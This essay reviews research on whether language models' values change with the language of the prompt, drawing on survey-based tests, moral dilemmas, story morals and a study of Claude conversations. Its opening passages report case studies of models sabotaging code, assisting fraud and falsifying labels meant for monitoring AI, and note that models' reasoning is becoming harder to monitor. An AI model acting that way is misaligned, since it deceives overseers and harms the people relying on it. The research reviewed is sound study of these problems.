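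The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov's team showed that some training can carry over to very different situations, but good results on their tests don't rule out misconduct elsewhere. We can't tell from the incidents alone whether training about values failed to carry over or whether something else in the models' training encouraged the behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Anthropic presented four case studies in which leading models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. These case studies show that such behaviour occurs, but not how common it is.

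Asking models about their values, or reading their written reasoning, may also become a less reliable way to check what they do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The team at Anthropic therefore also inspects the numbers inside a model as it works. The search for a moral direction in BERT also examined such numbers, but Anthropic's aim is to catch misconduct that the model doesn't mention.

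There is some evidence that training can generalise well when researchers know exactly which failure they want to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

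All ten problems already had public tests, so somebody had noticed each failure, described it and found a way to score it. Standards that people rarely put into words are the least likely to have such a test, so the first sign that a model has broken one may be a complaint from a person it has harmed.

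## Whether a model's values change with the language of the prompt

The language of a prompt is a strong clue to who is writing, so a model that predicts text well should use it. If models learn each community's values from its writing, their answers to questions in Arabic should resemble the survey answers of Arabic speakers, and their answers in Dutch should resemble those of the Dutch. This requires that a model's answers differ between languages and that the differences match those between the speakers. A model that approved of divorce more in Arabic than in Dutch would probably meet the first requirement but not the second.

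### How researchers test the prediction

Most of the questions come from the World Values Survey, which has tracked people's values and beliefs around the world since 1981, or from its European counterpart, the European Values Study. In both, people rate how justifiable acts such as divorce or cheating on taxes are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Researchers put the translated questions to a model, repeat each one because the answers vary from run to run, and compare the average with the answers of people in countries where the language is spoken.

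Even careful translations of a survey question can differ in meaning. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, gives the example of "having casual sex". The German version describes frequent changes of partner in short-lived relationships, while the Arabic version describes sex outside marriage. People who took the survey in Arabic saw the same wording as the model, so it is still fair to compare their answers with the model's. But if a model gives stricter answers in Arabic than in English, the difference in wording may be the only reason.

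Models also don't always answer as if they were people. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how important leisure was in its life, it sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes chose "not at all important", with the explanation that an AI doesn't need leisure. Telling the model to answer from a human perspective reduces this problem. The order of the options can also change the answer, because some models tend to choose whichever comes first.

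Many countries share a language, so a question in Spanish doesn't determine whether a model should answer like a Mexican or a Spaniard. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) therefore avoided Spanish and used languages largely confined to one of the surveyed countries, such as Burmese and Amharic. Developers also do much of post-training in English, which could lead a model to give the same trained answer in every language, regardless of what it learned from Arabic or Dutch text.

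The choice of statistic matters as well. Suppose people in one country rate divorce at 8 and bribery at 2, people in another rate them at 4 and 2, and a model answers 7 and 1 in both countries' languages. The model's answers correlate with each country's because they rank the two acts in the same order, but they don't reflect the countries' different ratings of divorce. To test the prediction, researchers also have to compare countries on the same question.

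### Which answers depend on the language

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, checked how stable models' answers are before looking for effects of language. They used 24 questions from the European Values Study in eight European languages, with the translations that human participants had seen. For each question they tried all 120 orders of the five answer options, two kinds of label for the options and three ways of ending the prompt. This gave 720 versions of each question in each language, or 5,760 across all eight languages.

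Most of the more than 30 models failed this check. On a first set of ten questions, only seven gave their most common answer in over 40 per cent of the versions on average, where random choice would produce about 20 per cent. All seven had gone through post-training. Even the most consistent model, a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1, averaged only 59 per cent across the 24 questions. A researcher who asks each question once, with the options in one order, could easily mistake this instability for a difference between languages.

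To separate the two, Labat and colleagues measured how much easier a model's answer is to predict for someone who knows the language of the question:

information from language = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty once the language is known

If a model agreed with a statement in every version in four languages and disagreed in every version in the other four, there would be one bit of uncertainty about its answer. Knowing the language would remove all of that uncertainty. If the model instead agreed in half the versions in each language, the uncertainty would still be one bit, but knowing the language would remove none of it.

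The effect of language depended heavily on the question. It was largest for whether people need a job to develop their talents, where knowing the language removed 0.56 of the 1.31 bits of uncertainty about the answer, or about 43 per cent. The next largest effects were for whether adult children have a duty to care for ailing parents, whether work should come before spare time, and whether having children is a duty to society. On work and spare time, the large Llama model's most common answer was "agree" in two languages, "disagree" in three and neutral in three.

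On other questions the language hardly mattered. In all eight languages, the most common answer from each of the seven models was to disagree that employers should favour men over women. Their answers were almost as unanimous that same-sex couples are equally good parents.

For four of the seven models, knowing the order of the options removed more uncertainty about the answers than knowing the language did. But there are 120 orders and only eight languages, so order is more likely to match the answers by chance. After Labat and colleagues adjusted for this, language mattered more than order in all seven models. They did not compare the models' answers with those of the people surveyed, so their results support only the first part of the prediction, and only for some subjects.

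Models also judge moral dilemmas differently in different languages, although these differences are harder to interpret. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, translated two collections of moral scenarios from English into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu, and asked seven models whether the actions were permissible. The verdicts in English, German and Chinese were often similar, while those in Hindi and Urdu differed from them. The models' explanations appealed more to duty and divine command in Hindi and Urdu, and more to consequences and social agreement in English and Spanish.

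The researchers see a parallel with surveys in which South Asians give more weight to authority and loyalty. But all seven models were fairly small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and in Hindi and Urdu they more often refused or failed to answer in the required format. A model that struggles with a language will give different verdicts in it whatever the language's speakers believe. The scenarios were also machine-translated, and the benchmark has no answers from Hindi or Urdu speakers to compare with. One part of the analysis linked sanctity to the models' verdicts more strongly in English than in Hindi or Urdu. Farid and colleagues attribute this to the training data rather than to real cultural norms.

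### Whether the differences match the speakers

The most direct test of the second part of the prediction covers most of the countries in the two surveys. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, about 13 acts. They put each question to the model ten times in each language and averaged the answers. If a survey had used several languages in a country, they weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the questionnaires. They then calculated how far apart each pair of countries was:

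distance = square root of the average squared difference between two countries' scores

For the two made-up countries above, the distance is √((4² + 0²)/2), or 2.8, in the survey and zero in the model's answers.

The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but related languages did not clearly group together. Its answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. Many differences between WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and the rest of the world were smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, while differences within each of the two groups tended to be slightly larger.

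| Acts | How the model's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Cheating on taxes, taking bribes, dodging fares, claiming benefits falsely | Harsher than people's, with almost no variation between countries |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Much less varied, and close to the range of WEIRD countries |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside WEIRD countries, with no consistent direction inside them |
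| Political violence | Generally more accepting, and more varied between countries |

The second row accounts for most of the convergence. In one place, Vicario and colleagues describe the model as stricter on these matters than people outside WEIRD countries. That doesn't fit their other results. WEIRD populations are more accepting, so a model that answers like them should be more lenient than people elsewhere.

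Some of the convergence comes from the method. The surveys used only Spanish in 12 of the countries and territories, so the model's answers are the same for all of them. The model's English score makes up 86 per cent of Kenya's score, which necessarily brings Kenya close to Britain. The method can't explain all of it, since most non-Western countries outside Latin America were surveyed in languages that no Western country in the data used. But the loss of diversity is probably smaller than the distances suggest, and when a Kenyan asks a model a question in English, the model has no information that the person is Kenyan.

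Naming a culture in the prompt brings a model's answers closer to that culture's values than changing the language does. *LLMs and Cultural Values* compared prompts in each country's language with English prompts that asked for the view of, for example, an Egyptian or a Brazilian. It correlated the answers with national scores on six dimensions from a survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. On individualism, the average correlation across the ten models was 0.36 with the local language alone and 0.78 with an English prompt that named the culture. On indulgence, which concerns how freely a society lets people enjoy themselves, the averages were 0.02 and 0.66. Naming the culture in its own language was no better than naming it in English.

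So the models had learned a lot about how countries differ, but changing the prompt's language didn't reliably make them use it. Some of what they had learned was stereotype. When asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, one model's answer was leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Whatever the prompt, the models, including those from Chinese companies, kept giving answers typical of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

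Older models had already failed this test. In 2023 Hämmerl and colleagues looked in multilingual models for the moral direction that others had found in BERT. The models' moral judgements differed between languages, but the differences did not necessarily match those between people in the countries concerned. *LLMs and Cultural Values* describes a similar result from the same year by Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, who had three models fill in blanks in survey statements in 13 languages.

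### Lessons from stories

Questionnaires specify which values a model should consider. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) left that choice open by asking for the moral of a story. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into the languages of all 14 countries. For each story in each language, three people each wrote a moral, for a total of 588. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

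The morals written by the two leading models resembled people's morals more closely than people's morals resembled each other, and readers generally preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people. But both models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals mentioned justice. When software sorted the morals by Schwartz's ten values, security and benevolence were even more common in the models' morals than in people's, while power, achievement and hedonism were rarer.

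This may not be a loss of cultural variety, because most of the variety among the human morals wasn't cultural. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the morals two people wrote for the same story in different languages scored 0.42 on average. When both people wrote in the same language, the score was only 0.011 higher, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The human morals in different languages also came from different people, whereas all of GPT-4o's came from one model, so we should expect the model's to be more alike even if it reflected every culture perfectly.

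A fairer test would have a model write several morals in each language. It would then check whether morals in the same language were more alike than morals in different languages, and whether that gap was about as large as it is for people. The existing data show that one model can't stand in for a crowd of readers, but they are weaker evidence that it understates differences between cultures.

Wu and Piper also found that two people who read a story in its original language agreed with each other about as much as two who read it in translation, so translation didn't noticeably flatten or distort the human answers. Wu and Piper discarded about 12 per cent of the morals people gave because they resembled models' answers too closely. That could have exaggerated the gap between people and models, but putting them back didn't change the main results.

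### The values Claude expresses in conversation

All these tests gave the model tasks that few users would give it. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, instead studied 309,815 real conversations in which users had asked for something subjective, such as advice or feedback. The sample had about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) with the 20 languages people used most with Claude.

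The researchers started with 3,307 values from an earlier study and grouped them into 339. Claude marked which of the 339 each reply expressed, and a statistical method similar to factor analysis reduced the marks to four scales. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that a language would not score high on warmth just because its speakers more often wanted comfort.

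| Scale | Where the replies leaned most each way |
|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Deference in Arabic, caution in English |
| Warmth or rigour | Warmth in Hindi and Arabic, rigour in English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
| Candour or execution (getting results) | Candour in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

Differences between languages were largest on the scales for warmth and candour. Anthropic suggests, for example, that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker could ask about the same business plan and come away with different ideas of how good it is.

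The four scales capture only 15 per cent of the variation between replies. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Sonnet 4.6 marked the values and was also one of the three models under study. Hindi speakers must choose between polite and familiar forms of "you", and a model could mistake ordinary courtesy for warmth. Anthropic tested for such effects by translating 800 conversations into eight languages, but could not rule them out completely.

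The study didn't compare Claude's replies with the values of the people who speak each language, so it can't show whether Claude has adopted those values. Warmth and brevity are closer to manners than to the goals and standards that surveys measure. They could vary by language while Claude's values stay the same, just as a doctor can be gentler with one patient than another but want the same thing for both.

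### Which explanation fits best

Differences in what words mean must explain some of the results, as the versions of "casual sex" show. But related languages should then produce similar answers, and in the test with gpt-4o-mini they did not clearly do so. In the European study, language had the largest effect on a question about jobs and talents, which has no obvious value word that would be hard to translate. People also answered the same translated questions, so a shift in meaning should move their answers and the model's in the same direction, and can't easily explain why the two differ.

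Uneven amounts of text explain more, since they fit both the erratic verdicts in Hindi and Urdu and the closer match with people in English-speaking and Western European countries. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) found internal representations of seven values across 16 languages in models from three families, and traced the differences between languages to how much text each had. But a shortage of text can't explain why an English prompt that mentions Egypt brings a model closer to Egyptians than an Arabic prompt does, unless the model learned about Egyptian values mostly from outsiders writing in English.

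Farid and colleagues tried to trace the moral reasoning of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, by searching those data for phrases from its answers to 75 scenarios. Its reasoning was closest to texts on psychology, education and law, though it seldom copied them. All 75 scenarios were in English, so the search can't show why answers differ between languages. A shared phrase also doesn't prove that a document influenced the answer. For example, some phrases matched privacy policies from the institute that built the model, which are unlikely to have influenced its moral reasoning.

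Post-training best explains the answers that hardly change. Developers train models to avoid discrimination and harm, and Labat and colleagues point out that the most uniform answers concerned women, same-sex parents and the environment, while answers about work and family duty varied. Agreement among speakers of different languages can't explain this pattern. In the 11-country comparison, people's views on homosexuality varied more between countries than their views on any other question, but the models' answers hardly varied when only the language changed. The harsh verdicts on tax cheats and fare dodgers also fit the post-training explanation.

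The model's answers on political violence do not change with the language of the prompt, since developers presumably train models to condemn it in every language. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depended on how the model interpreted the term. Post-training can't be the only reason models fail to match speakers, because the models that failed in 2023 had not been trained as assistants.

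The evidence therefore fits two causes acting together. Pretraining gives models default values that lean towards those of the countries that produce the most text, and post-training then makes their answers more uniform on the subjects developers care about. On other subjects, the language of the prompt does influence the answers, but not reliably. The survey and story studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so the balance between these influences may have changed since.

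Labat and colleagues included some models without post-training, but those models' answers to multiple-choice questions were too unstable to interpret. Having a model continue stories before and after post-training, as in the proposed test for bias towards men, would suit this question better. If the neighbours in its Hindi stories condemned a daughter who left her ageing parents about as often as Hindi speakers do in surveys, but only before post-training, the model would have learned Hindi speakers' values from their language and then lost them in post-training.
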